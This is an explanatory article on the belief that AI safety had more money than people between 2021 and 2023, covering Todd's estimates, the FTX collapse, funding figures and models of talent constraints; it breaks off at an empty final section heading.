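# The funding overhang and the talent constraint in AI safety, 2021 to 2023

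## Who paid for AI safety work, and the claim that money was no longer scarce

The funding overhang in AI safety was a period, roughly from mid-2021 to autumn 2022, when many people in the field believed they had more money than they could spend well, but too few people. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The belief faded as share and cryptocurrency prices fell during 2022 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November. By mid-2023, grantmakers were reporting more good applicants than they could fund.

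Adding donations and careers together to estimate how much effort goes into a problem requires a rate for converting one into the other. In AI safety, that rate seems to have changed a lot in about two years.

### The field and its funders

In 2021 the field was small. Some researchers worked on technical problems, such as getting machine-learning systems to do what their designers intend, or understanding what happens inside them. Others worked on governance, meaning what governments and companies should do about AI. University groups included the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Independent non-profits included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, and newer organizations such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. A growing number of people worked alone, on grants. AI companies,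 chiefly DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also employed safety researchers, but donors could do little to help them, so the argument over money was mostly about the non-profits, universities and individuals.

Much of the money for these came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, and specifically from its longtermist funding, which is meant to improve the long-run future. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on giving away most of their fortune. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began to fund AI safety in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), as Open Philanthropy has been called since 18 November 2025.

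The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made grants since 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It combines the judgements of several evaluators to choose recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, pools donations from individuals and larger funders, including Open Philanthropy. It specialises in small grants, often to one person who wants to retrain or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant has been about $25,000, compared with roughly $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money made at the FTX exchange, opened in February 2022 and closed nine months later.

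### A funder and a vacancy

A funding overhang exists when there is more money for good projects than the people able to carry them out can use. For example, a funder might set aside $300,000 a year for a small laboratory to hire three researchers at $100,000 each. If the laboratory finds only one person able to do the work, $200,000 goes unspent. The laboratory is then talent-constrained, because a second suitable researcher would add a year of research every year, while another $100,000 would add nothing. If five suitable people had applied, the laboratory would have been funding-constrained, because it could have paid only three of them. Most real cases lie somewhere between the two.

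Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, put the comparison more exactly in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. To test this, he suggested asking the leaders of a field how they would trade extra funding against a potential hire. Their answer gives an exchange rate, the amount in donations that they judge as valuable as one more researcher, or one more year of a researcher's work. If the director of the imaginary laboratory would turn down any gift below $1 million a year to keep her one researcher, the rate is ten times his salary and she is badly short of people. If she would let him go for a little over $100,000, she can presumably replace him, and she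 needs money rather than people.

Todd also pointed out that money can always be converted into talent at some rate. In a talent-constrained field, money still buys progress, but slowly and at high cost, because employers have to offer unusually high salaries or wait for new people to train.

An overhang depends on the funder's bar, which is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which the funder will still make a grant. In an October 2021 talk, published by 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said that funders in global development were holding out for projects about as good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell estimated did 15 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people. He found the bar for longtermist work harder to locate, and could say only that a project with a reasonable shot at doing something useful in AI safety had a reasonable shot at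 funding.

The standard for a "good" AI safety project was vague, and the size of the overhang depended on where funders set it. If funders had been satisfied with funding green energy research, which Todd gave as an example of a cause that could absorb billions, they would have had no surplus.

### The claim from 2015 to 2021

Money was scarce in the movement's first years. In 80,000 Hours' November 2020 conversation *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalled that around 2012 plenty of people were interested but hardly any had money, and that his own organisation started out paying about £15,000 a year.

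By 2015 Todd thought that talent had become scarcer than money, and his argument in 80,000 Hours was largely about growth rates. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away as much as $8 billion, but it was granting only several tens of millions a year. A 5 per cent return on $8 billion is $400 million a year, and spending the principal over 40 years adds another $200 million, so its funds would keep growing unless grants rose enormously. Todd also expected donations from people who were earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income) to increase about tenfold in a couple of years. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of people able to do the work on a similar scale. He therefore expected the shortage of talent relative to money to grow over the next two to five years, and thought more people should leave earning to give for direct work.

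AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Two university institutes had recently raised large academic grants and might not be able to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd said he knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but did not think there were enough of them. He thought raising salaries would not help much, because the skills take many years to learn and few people were interested.

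The $1 million is probably the best evidence that money was no longer scarce. A funder with billions behind it looked at actual proposals and stopped giving, though it set the bar itself. The evidence from unnamed donors is harder to weigh. Todd also mentioned that some funders were holding back because they doubted the research could make progress at all. They were waiting for a result, which is not quite the same as a shortage of staff.

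In November 2018, 80,000 Hours published a list of misconceptions about "talent gaps". Its first point was that problem areas lack specific skills, so a general call for talent is misleading. In April 2019, the organisation added a similar warning to the top of the 2015 article.

Around this time Todd also had doubts about the substance of the claim. No new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared, the total that donors were likely to give was growing slowly, and between 2017 and 2019 the number of people seemed to be catching up with the money. Leaders of effective altruist organisations still rated talent as the tighter limit in a 2019 survey. By July 2021, when Todd described these doubts in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, he no longer held them. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies had since soared, and FTX, which had not existed in 2015, had just raised money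 at a valuation of $18 billion. Its founders said they meant to give away most of their wealth. By Todd's very rough estimate, donors had now committed about $46 billion, and the overhang was larger than ever.

He illustrated the change with numbers he called "semi-made-up". They are useful mainly because they express the overhang as the income the money could yield forever minus the cost of employing everyone the donors would want to employ.

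| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income, at 2 per cent | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| People in the movement | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Cost of employing 30 per cent of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The overhang grew sixfold even though the number of people tripled. But if the $50 billion had halved while the wage bill stayed the same, the overhang would have fallen by almost two thirds, to $275 million. A surplus of this kind rises and falls by a larger percentage than the fortunes behind it, and most of the growth in those fortunes had come from a few volatile assets.

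Todd saw this risk, and wrote that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value and that a crash in technology stocks and cryptocurrencies seemed fairly likely in the short term. He still thought a crash would shift the balance only somewhat, and expected the overhang to last at least five more years. In hindsight, five years looks much too long, at least for AI safety. By October 2021 he regretted the phrase "funding overhang" because it made funding sound easy to get.

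### Was it true of AI safety?

The $46 billion belonged to people interested in effective altruism, and much of it was always going to go to causes such as malaria nets. A surplus for the movement does not establish a surplus for any one cause within it. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the gaps in money and talent differ so much between causes that people choosing a career do better to consider each cause separately. Even in 2015, Todd had made exceptions for cash transfers to the poor, which could absorb almost any sum, and for groups campaigning against factory farming, which had more keen volunteers than they could afford to hire.

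80,000 Hours in 2021 applied the claim that money was no longer scarce only to longtermist work and to "meta" work, such as building the movement, and said a funding overhang was less obvious in global health. Todd included AI safety because it had started without a community of professionals whom donors could pay, so money took longer to turn into work there than in biosecurity, which already had one. If that is right, the shortage of people should have been worse in AI safety than in the movement at large.

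The organisations' own fundraising is more direct evidence, and at the end of 2021 much of it suggested that money was not scarce. MIRI was not running a fundraiser. It had about $30 million in cash and pledges and planned to spend around $6 million in 2022, so it had enough for about five years at that rate. CHAI had about $11 million, enough for roughly six years at its planned budget of $1.75 million. The Alignment Research Center was hiring and did not want donations. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had just left Oxford University to become independent, had enough money for two to three years and was not actively asking for more. Redwood Research suggested that extra funding would not let it produce much more.

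Some of these reserves had causes other than a lack of recruits. MIRI's came largely from big cryptocurrency gifts, including about $15.6 million from one anonymous donor in 2021. The gifts arrived as MIRI was winding down a research programme that had disappointed it and losing most of its engineers. CHAI had underspent because of the pandemic. Townsend (2021) was unsure how much a lack of money limited either CHAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, although he wrote *Research notes for “Beneficial artificial intelligence”* for Giving What We Can, a donors' organisation whose readers might give to them.

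Smaller and newer groups had less secure funding. AI Impacts, which does background research on how AI may develop, had about six months of its planned budget in hand. AI Safety Support, which coached people trying to enter the field, had about eight. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hires staff and buys services for university groups, was asking the public for donations. Many organisations, including well-funded ones, also recommended other recipients, and they named the Long-Term Future Fund far more often than any other. Some may have hoped for grants from it, but only for a small share of its money, so self-interest alone probably doesn't explain the recommendation. They apparently thought that individuals at the edge of the field could still use money.

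An organisation that says it does not need money is, almost by definition, one that funders already support. Applicants whom funders turned down had no accounts to publish. The evidence for an overhang in 2021 is therefore good for the established laboratories and institutes, but much weaker for people still trying to enter the field, who were also the most exposed when funding shrank.

### The episode in outline

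- **November 2015:** Todd argues that effective altruism, AI safety included, is shorter of people than of money.
- **July 2021:** After two or three years of doubt he revives the claim, on the strength of rising share prices and the new FTX fortune.
- **February 2022:** The FTX Future Fund opens. Over the following months technology shares and cryptocurrencies fall.
- **11 November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund comes to an end.
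- **First half of 2023:** Open Philanthropy resets its bar, and by the middle of the year grantmakers report more good applicants than they can pay.
- **Late 2023:** *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey of the field's research, urges its readers to donate because "some good work is bottlenecked by money".

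## How much money was pledged, how much was spent, and how both changed

### The $46.1 billion

Todd's $46 billion was an estimate of committed capital, meaning wealth that its owners would probably give away at some point. Most of it was still in shares or cryptocurrency. 80,000 Hours published his table in July 2021, with his warning that he had estimated most of the figures off the top of his head.

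| Donors | Committed, $ billion | Todd's basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90 per cent of Moskovitz's net worth of $25 billion |
| FTX founders | 16.5 | Sam Bankman-Fried's net worth of $16.2 billion, and his colleagues' plans to give |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | $100 million a year, discounted at 4 per cent |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly far too low |
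| Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs | 0.8 | 25 per cent of $3.1 billion in pledges |
| Giving What We Can | 0.5 | $2.3 billion in pledges, if 80 per cent of people drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | |

Todd based the two largest lines on Forbes's estimate of each founder's net worth and his own judgement of how much the founder would give. He assumed 90 per cent for Moskovitz. He named no percentage for Bankman-Fried, who had co-founded FTX and the trading firm Alameda, but relied on press reports that Bankman-Fried meant to donate most of his money. If Bankman-Fried was also going to give 90 per cent, about $2 billion of that line's total had to come from his colleagues.

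Todd converted the yearly gifts of GiveWell's other donors, $100 million a year, into a lump sum of equal present value. He put it at $3.3 billion, which requires a rate of 3 per cent, but the 4 per cent rate he names gives $2.5 billion. The error is small compared with his overall total, which he says could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

The two big fortunes made up 85 per cent of the total, and one of them was very new. In April 2021 Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at about $9 billion, and a private funding round in July added $7.9 billion to it. About a sixth of the movement's committed capital therefore came from investors' recent valuation of one private company.

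Todd did not trust that price much. He pointed out that the founders held most of FTX's shares and could not sell a large part of them without driving the price down. He thought the price could easily fall by 80 per cent, which would have cut the total by $13 billion, more than his stated margin of error. He estimated that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were about five times as volatile as Facebook shares, so they accounted for most of the portfolio's risk but less than half of its value.

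He also made almost no allowance for rich donors changing their minds. But he left out everyone who had not yet committed, including a likely new donor whose giving he thought might be worth tens of billions.

### From wealth to yearly grants

Deployed funding is the money that donors grant or spend in a given year. Todd put it at about $420 million for the movement, which he described as just over 1 per cent of committed capital. However, $420 million is 0.9 per cent of the $46.1 billion committed. The two figures also come from different dates, as he had estimated the spending in early 2020, using Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017 to 2019.

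Annual giving had grown by 2021. Karnofsky and Berger (2022), in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021. Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022), in *Outreach Update for Board*, estimated that GiveWell had raised about $540 million that year, up from $236 million in 2020. Open Philanthropy provided $300 million of GiveWell's total, so counting that money once leaves about $640 million, or 1.4 per cent of committed capital, before adding any other donor. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) puts the combined giving of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy at about $700 million a year, though that total may count some grants twice.

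Whichever figure is right, the movement was giving away much less than its own leaders thought it should. When organisers of a 2020 leaders' meeting asked what share of its capital the movement should give each year, the median answer was 3 per cent, which would have been about $1.4 billion.

The donors with the most wealth were also not giving in proportion to it:

| Donors | Share of committed capital, July 2021 | Share of deployed funding, early 2020 estimate |
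|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 49 per cent | 60 per cent |
| FTX founders | 36 per cent | Very little |
| GiveWell's other donors | 7 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Everyone else | 8 per cent | 20 per cent |

In July 2021 the FTX founders were still giving only millions of dollars a year. Their shares were hard to sell and they had not set up a foundation. More than a third of the money in Todd's table was therefore almost entirely unspent.

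He also counted $100 million a year from GiveWell's ordinary donors as $3.3 billion of committed capital, but the same amount from a hypothetical new billionaire as $20 billion, because he expected the billionaire to give away a fortune eventually. Both would have paid for the same number of salaries that year, even though the billionaire added about six times as much to his estimate of committed capital.

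Donors also choose how fast to give. Open Philanthropy's grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then kept them at that level for several years while it evaluated its progress and hired staff. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give away everything within their lifetimes, and Todd thought this would require giving about $1 billion a year fairly soon.

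*Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (November 2022), by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, plots Open Philanthropy's yearly funding against Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth. The two showed little correlation, so donors' share prices would have been a poor predictor of Open Philanthropy's grants. But a few years of data from one funder cannot rule out a delayed effect, and any single year is noisy because Open Philanthropy records the full amount of a multi-year grant at once.

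### How much of it reached AI safety

Only a small part of these grants went to AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (last updated January 2025) collects earlier estimates and adds up the main funders' grant databases. The Centre for Effective Altruism had estimated total spending at about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours estimated the movement's spending at about $40 million in 2019. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives a range for 2020. For 2023, McAleese gives separate figures for the three main funds.

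| Year | AI safety spending | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | Whole field |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruist donors |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Work to reduce risk from AI |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Open Philanthropy ($46 million), Survival and Flourishing Fund ($30 million), Long-Term Future Fund ($4.3 million) |

The rows cover different sets of donors, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of growth. In McAleese's own count of the main funds, giving rose by an average of about $13 million a year.

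The $40 million spent on AI safety in 2019 was about a tenth of what the movement spent each year, and less than a thousandth of the $46.1 billion in wealth that Todd counted in 2021. McAleese's rule of thumb is that a researcher costs an employer about twice their salary, including taxes, benefits, office space and computing. At a salary of $100,000, $40 million would pay for 200 researchers for a year. The $46.1 billion would pay for about 230,000, roughly 30 times Todd's estimate of the movement's active members.

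The yearly figures do not show exactly what researchers could spend. In 2021 Open Philanthropy made a five-year, $11 million grant to CHAI, the Berkeley group. The whole sum counts towards 2021 and none towards the next four years, although it comes to $2.2 million a year, more than CHAI's planned budget. A count can also miss grants because of how they are labelled. Open Philanthropy's downloadable database at one time gave each grant only one label, so a grant of over $13 million from March 2022 appeared under "longtermism" and not under AI. The grants labelled AI came to just $1.8 million for the first eight months of that year.

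McAleese's chart also leaves out several kinds of money, the largest regular item being the AI companies' own spending on safety. He estimated this for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture by multiplying the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary and then doubling the result. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, and he thought it was probably too low because companies such as OpenAI spend so much on computing. Including it would add 40 per cent to the three funders' total for 2023, but it is reasonable to leave it out because independent researchers could not apply for any of it.

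He also excluded most academic research. His conservative guess for work that universities pay for without the movement's help was $1 million in a normal year. A new programme at the US National Science Foundation, to which Open Philanthropy also contributed, raised that guess to $11 million for 2023. His upper bound for academic funding was $64 million. Nearly all of that range depends on how much neighbouring work on machine learning is counted as AI safety.

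The biggest omission is a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency worth $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The gift was more than 16 times what the movement spent on AI safety in 2019. Including it would have badly distorted a chart of yearly spending, because money in an institute's reserves has not yet been spent. However, McAleese included other large cryptocurrency gifts, among them $25 million to the same institute and $15.6 million to MIRI, which distort the chart in the same way on a smaller scale.

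His total for 2022 depends on the FTX Future Fund, for which he counts about $32 million in AI safety grants up to August. He warns that this figure could be too high if the fund never paid some of them. The figures are therefore least reliable for 2021 and 2022, when people were arguing over whether there was too much money.

### The slide of early 2022

Technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell during the first half of 2022. In July, Open Philanthropy announced that its available assets had fallen by about 40 per cent since the end of 2021. It attributed the decline entirely to the market, not to any change in its donors' plans.

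Open Philanthropy increased its funding for GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022 even though its assets had fallen by 40 per cent. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) gives the allocation as $350 million, which was $50 million (17 per cent) more than the year before but 30 per cent less than the $500 million tentatively planned. Berger and Favaloro attributed much of the increase to GiveWell finding more good projects. This money was for global health, so it is not direct evidence about AI safety funding, but it came from the same donors through the same organisation.

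In *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, Ugarte updated Todd's table in 2022 and put the total at $43 billion, give or take $15 billion. This was only 7 per cent less than a year earlier, because FTX's paper value was still rising and had almost made up for Moskovitz's large losses. Ugarte expected donors to spend about $600 million a year, partly because the new Future Fund had promised at least $100 million.

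The total looked nearly steady, but it depended more than before on a private company whose shares had no daily market price. Open Philanthropy's announcement was a better guide than the total, which gave little reason to worry.

Opinions differed on whether the overhang was already over. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (10 July 2022), Todd wrote that it seemed to have gone away. He preferred to talk about the bar for funding, which had dropped as money came in and had since risen a bit. He guessed that the bar for longtermist work had fallen from perhaps 10 units of cost-effectiveness in 2015 to 2, then risen to 3. He thought money was still easier to get than before 2019. A commenter thought that longtermist work had been firmly in an overhang for three years and still was, with some key work "barely funding constrained at all".

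Part of this disagreement was about the word "overhang", which could suggest that extra money was worthless, a view neither of them held. They were fairly close on the facts, and their exchange suggests that four months before FTX failed, the fall in the markets had not yet made money scarce for longtermist projects. But these were the impressions of two well-connected people, and an applicant whom funders had just rejected might have disagreed.

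### The recalculations of November 2022

Bankman-Fried's fortune, estimated at $24 billion earlier in the year according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022), disappeared within days. In *FTX Crisis. What we know and some forecasts*, an Effective Altruism Forum post begun on 8 November, Young, Sempere and colleagues (2022) broke the fortune down into Alameda (46 per cent), the main FTX exchange (39 per cent) and FTX's American branch (13 per cent). Alameda held large amounts of FTX's own digital token, so when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from the exchange, all three were in danger together. Young, Sempere and colleagues gave each a 60 to 85 per cent chance of becoming worthless.

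In the comments, a user called jmsdao suggested updating Todd's table, and another commenter tried. Forbes now put Moskovitz's net worth at $5.8 billion, 90 per cent of which is $5.2 billion. The commenter estimated perhaps $2 billion for the FTX founders and less than $1 billion for other cryptocurrency donors, and concluded that total wealth could be down by about 70 per cent.

The $5.8 billion figure was much too low. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* (2022) that public figures for the couple's wealth substantially understated the money available. They left out money already in foundations, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, was a smaller part of the portfolio than some people assumed. On 20 November, Moskovitz wrote that Bloomberg's estimate of $11.3 billion was about right if you added $3 billion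 of foundation assets, while the Forbes figure was roughly half of Bloomberg's. The commenter then revised the fall to about 55 per cent.

Both answers can be reproduced by leaving the rest of Todd's table as it was:

| $ billion | July 2021 | First attempt | With Moskovitz's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| FTX founders | 16.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
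| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone else | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Total | 46.1 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
| Fall since July 2021 | | 71 per cent | 54 per cent |

The true fall was probably somewhat larger than 55 per cent. FTX was bankrupt by the time of the correction, and counting its founders' wealth as zero makes the fall 59 per cent. The comparison also includes foundation assets in the later figure but not in the earlier one. If the foundations held a similar $3 billion in 2021, adding it raises the fall to about 61 per cent. Sempere thought the total had peaked at close to $50 billion, so the fall from the peak would be larger still. However, the table leaves out any donors who had joined since 2021, and including them would make the fall smaller.

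Two well-known trackers had disagreed by a factor of about two on the size of the largest surviving fortune. A short public message from its owner changed the estimate for the whole movement by $8 billion. Anyone using such a total to decide whether the field needs money or people should probably allow for an error of that size.

FTX accounted for more than half of the loss in the corrected table, $14.5 billion out of $25.1 billion. In 2021 FTX money had paid for very little, so losing it then would have affected almost nobody's salary. By November 2022 the Future Fund had been making grants for most of a year, and people had taken jobs and made plans relying on them. Moskovitz's losses also differed from Bankman-Fried's in that Meta's shares recovered strongly in 2023, while the FTX fortune never came back.

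### Spending on movement-building

Grants for building the movement also rose and fell sharply, but with a delay. They totaled $109 million in 2021, $193 million in 2022 and $117 million in 2023, according to a report that the Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors, commissioned from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH). The report covers work that helps indirectly, such as recruiting and training people, raising money, comparing causes, and running events and student groups.

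CEARCH left FTX's grants out of these figures because the bankruptcy estate was demanding money back from recipients, which CEARCH thought made the grants more like loans. The 77 per cent jump in 2022 therefore came from other funders, mainly Open Philanthropy, which gave $299 million of the $419 million over the three years. Open Philanthropy's grants for building the field of global catastrophic risks, which include risks from AI, tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell to twice the 2021 level in 2023.

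Spending on movement-building peaked in the year when Open Philanthropy's assets shrank by 40 per cent and FTX collapsed. The cut came in 2023, while share prices were recovering. Funders plan ahead and commit money before they pay it, so a delay of about a year is not surprising. An organisation could therefore see no change in its grants during the whole market slide and then face a sharp cut.

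About two thirds of the money, $274 million, went to longtermist causes, including $106 million for finding and developing talent, which was supposed to relieve the shortage of people. CEARCH found that organisations in the movement spent roughly 58 per cent of their budgets on salaries. On that basis, the $76 million drop in 2023 equals about 440 salaries of $100,000, though multi-year grants will have reduced the effect on some recipients. The 2023 total was still 7 per cent higher than the 2021 total.

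The movement's total grants fell much less than its wealth had. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) combines several funders' databases, and a reader who compared 2024 with 2022 found that longtermist grants had fallen by 13 per cent and global health grants by 9 per cent. A quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants showed that AI received more money than in the preceding years, while the other areas received about the same.

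## How a surplus of money can coexist with a shortage of people

### Todd's model as a formula

Todd's "semi-made-up" numbers from July 2021 fit into one line:

yearly surplus = capital × withdrawal rate − people × share employed by donors × cost per person

The first part is the income donors could spend each year without running down their fortunes. The second is the total wages of everyone in the movement they would employ. Using his inputs for 2021, the difference is $1,000 million − $225 million = $775 million.

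Now suppose that capital falls by 55 per cent, from Todd's $46.1 billion to $20.7 billion. Suppose also that the movement has grown from 7,500 to 9,000 people, that donors still employ 30 per cent of them, and that each employee costs $150,000 instead of $100,000. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular date. Income is then $414 million and the wage bill is $405 million. The surplus has shrunk by 99 per cent, to $9 million, although capital is still twice what it was in 2015.

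Most of the drop in the surplus comes from the fall in capital, which alone would cut it from $775 million to $189 million. The extra people account for another $45 million of the drop, and the higher cost per person accounts for the remaining $135 million.

When income and wages are this close, a small error can turn a surplus into a deficit. The mistaken November 2022 estimate of $13.3 billion, which relied on Forbes's low figure for Moskovitz's fortune, would imply a yearly deficit of $139 million with the same wage bill.

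The withdrawal rate matters about as much. In a footnote for 80,000 Hours, Todd explained that he chose 2 per cent because studies of past markets often find that an investor holding mostly shares can withdraw 2 to 3 per cent a year forever without losing real value. But he was comparing this permanent income with people whose careers might last 30 years. If donors were willing to spend the capital over those 30 years, he thought they could withdraw 3 or 4 per cent a year.

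| Withdrawal rate | Surplus with Todd's 2021 inputs | Surplus with the illustrative inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $775 million | $9 million |
| 3 per cent | $1,275 million | $216 million |
| 4 per cent | $1,775 million | $423 million |
| 10 per cent | $4,775 million | $1,665 million |

The last row is included because some people wanted to spend that fast. In the comments on the 80,000 Hours article, one reader who put the median date for transformative AI at 2030 suggested giving away about 10 per cent a year. Todd replied that a few of the leaders surveyed in 2020 had also chosen 10 per cent. People who expect powerful AI soon therefore see a much bigger surplus in the same fortune than people who expect it later. They also expect to have less time to train people, so the shortage of people looks worse to them too.

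The formula is also crude because it compares all of the movement's money with only its own members' wages, leaving out spending on malaria nets, computing and outsiders' salaries. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy expected the organization to split its money about evenly between longtermist work and global health. If half of the 2021 income went to global health and the other half had to cover the whole wage bill, the surplus would still be $275 million.

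The headcount is also generous. Todd corrected his article to clarify that his estimate of 7,400 was for "active" members, and that only about 2,300 had described themselves as highly engaged. If donors could hire only from the highly engaged, and employed 30 per cent of them, the wage bill would be $69 million and the surplus $931 million. This bigger surplus would be bad news, because it would mean there were fewer suitable people to hire.

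Todd also compared the total value of the movement's labour with its capital. He valued a year of a member's work at $50,000 to $500,000 and assumed 20 years of work per person, which gave $7.4 billion to $74 billion for the whole movement, with a central guess of about $20 billion. That was well below the movement's capital in 2021, but about equal to the $20.7 billion in the illustrative case. The range is too wide to support much, but the central guess is consistent with the formula's result that a fall in capital of a bit more than half was enough to eliminate the surplus.

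### Two flows of money and people

The formula compares totals and doesn't explain why money would sit unspent while people look for work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had argued in July 2022 that longtermist work still had an overhang, gave a better picture in *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022). It describes a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money from donors willing to pay for them. Some process matches the two, and work happens where they meet.

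What an extra dollar or an extra person does depends on which flow is larger:

| | More money arrives | More capable people arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Many more people than money | Donors can easily employ more people | Better candidates displace weaker ones, and the number employed hardly changes |
| Roughly balanced | Donors fund reasonable extra people or attract new ones | Some displace weaker candidates, pay may fall, and the total amount of work rises |
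| Many more good funding offers than people | Most of it goes into savings or other areas, and salaries may rise | Donors can employ them without dropping anyone else |

Cotton-Barratt thought many academic fields were in the first position, with many applicants for every doctoral place and professorship. More money in those fields creates more jobs, but output grows by a smaller percentage than employment because the best people would probably have found a post anyway. He placed longtermist work in the last position and expected it to stay there for a while, though not indefinitely.

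This picture suggests two ways to check for an overhang. If a field has one, a good new researcher should find funding without taking it from another researcher, and a large new donation should barely change employment. Fundraising statements from the end of 2021 fit this pattern for the best-funded AI safety groups, but less well for smaller groups that were short of money. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this difference, since he thought one kind of work, such as hiring alignment researchers into well-run organisations, could have an overhang while another useful kind could still absorb a lot of money.

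Max Clarke, a commenter, objected that the picture left out quality. Organisations hire only people above some line, so extra applicants below it don't reduce a surplus of money. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but added that whether someone is above the line depends a lot on their knowledge of the context and on somebody finding the right role for them. So training and better matching can increase the supply of suitable people, but both take time from people who already know the field.

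A donor who can't find a good project in 2022 can keep the money for 2023, but a researcher who spends 2022 doing something else loses that year of research. Cotton-Barratt thought donations remained useful during an overhang mainly because donors would hold the extra money until a year when it was scarce. A small donor who funded something a larger donor would have funded anyway was, in effect, adding to the larger donor's savings.

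Donors choose how much to spend each year and how much to save, so an overhang can end while they still have a great deal of money. If a funder becomes more pessimistic about future donations, it may reasonably cut this year's grants, and applicants will then find money scarce even though billions remain unspent.

### Which people were missing

In July 2021 Todd wrote that longtermist donors needed three kinds of people in order to spend more: researchers who could think of large new projects, founders and managers who could run those projects and hire staff, and grantmakers who could judge which projects deserved money. 80,000 Hours called these shortages bottlenecks in ideas, management and vetting. Todd thought one more founder or grantmaker could easily release millions of dollars that would otherwise stay invested.

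In his October 2021 talk for 80,000 Hours, Todd said that many of the movement's organisations would struggle to spend over $10 million a year well. Raising yearly spending from about $400 million to his target of $1 billion would take 60 new organisations of that size, each with someone able to lead it, which is why founders mattered so much. Todd preferred "megaprojects" that could each use $100 million a year, of which six would be enough. He admitted that he didn't know what they should be, so ideas were again a bottleneck.

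Few people could fill these roles. Todd gave the examples of leading an AI research laboratory and founding an organisation like the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Such roles required management skill, deep knowledge of the problem, and the trust of others in the field to handle millions of dollars.

Successful founders from the technology industry weren't an obvious substitute. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours article, who had co-founded several companies, thought it was hard to bridge the two cultures. He said founders were often overconfident and had little time to learn about the field, and hardly any he knew would accept a few years of low status while learning. Another commenter looked at the founders behind three of Open Philanthropy's largest grants and found that they were senior people with long records as executives, often with scientific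 experience too.

An incubator for longtermist projects tried to produce more founders, but it closed after a while. One commenter recalled, while warning that they might be misremembering, that it had found too few potential founders, too few ready-to-use ideas, and nobody to run the incubator itself. This is second-hand evidence about a single project, but it suggests that the shortages made each other worse. New leaders need experienced leaders to train them, and hardly any could be spared.

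The same roles lose value when money becomes scarce. A founder who can put $10 million a year to good use is worth more to donors with that much lying idle than to donors who would have to take it from another good project. In *How 80,000 Hours has changed some of our advice after the collapse of FTX* (May 2023), 80,000 Hours announced that it had moved founding new projects from its "priority paths", the careers it recommends most strongly, to a list of careers that are high-impact but especially competitive. It did this partly because funding had shrunk and partly because many new projects had started recently, which probably made the next one less valuable. It's hard to say how much each reason contributed.

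### Why organisations rejected people while complaining of a talent shortage

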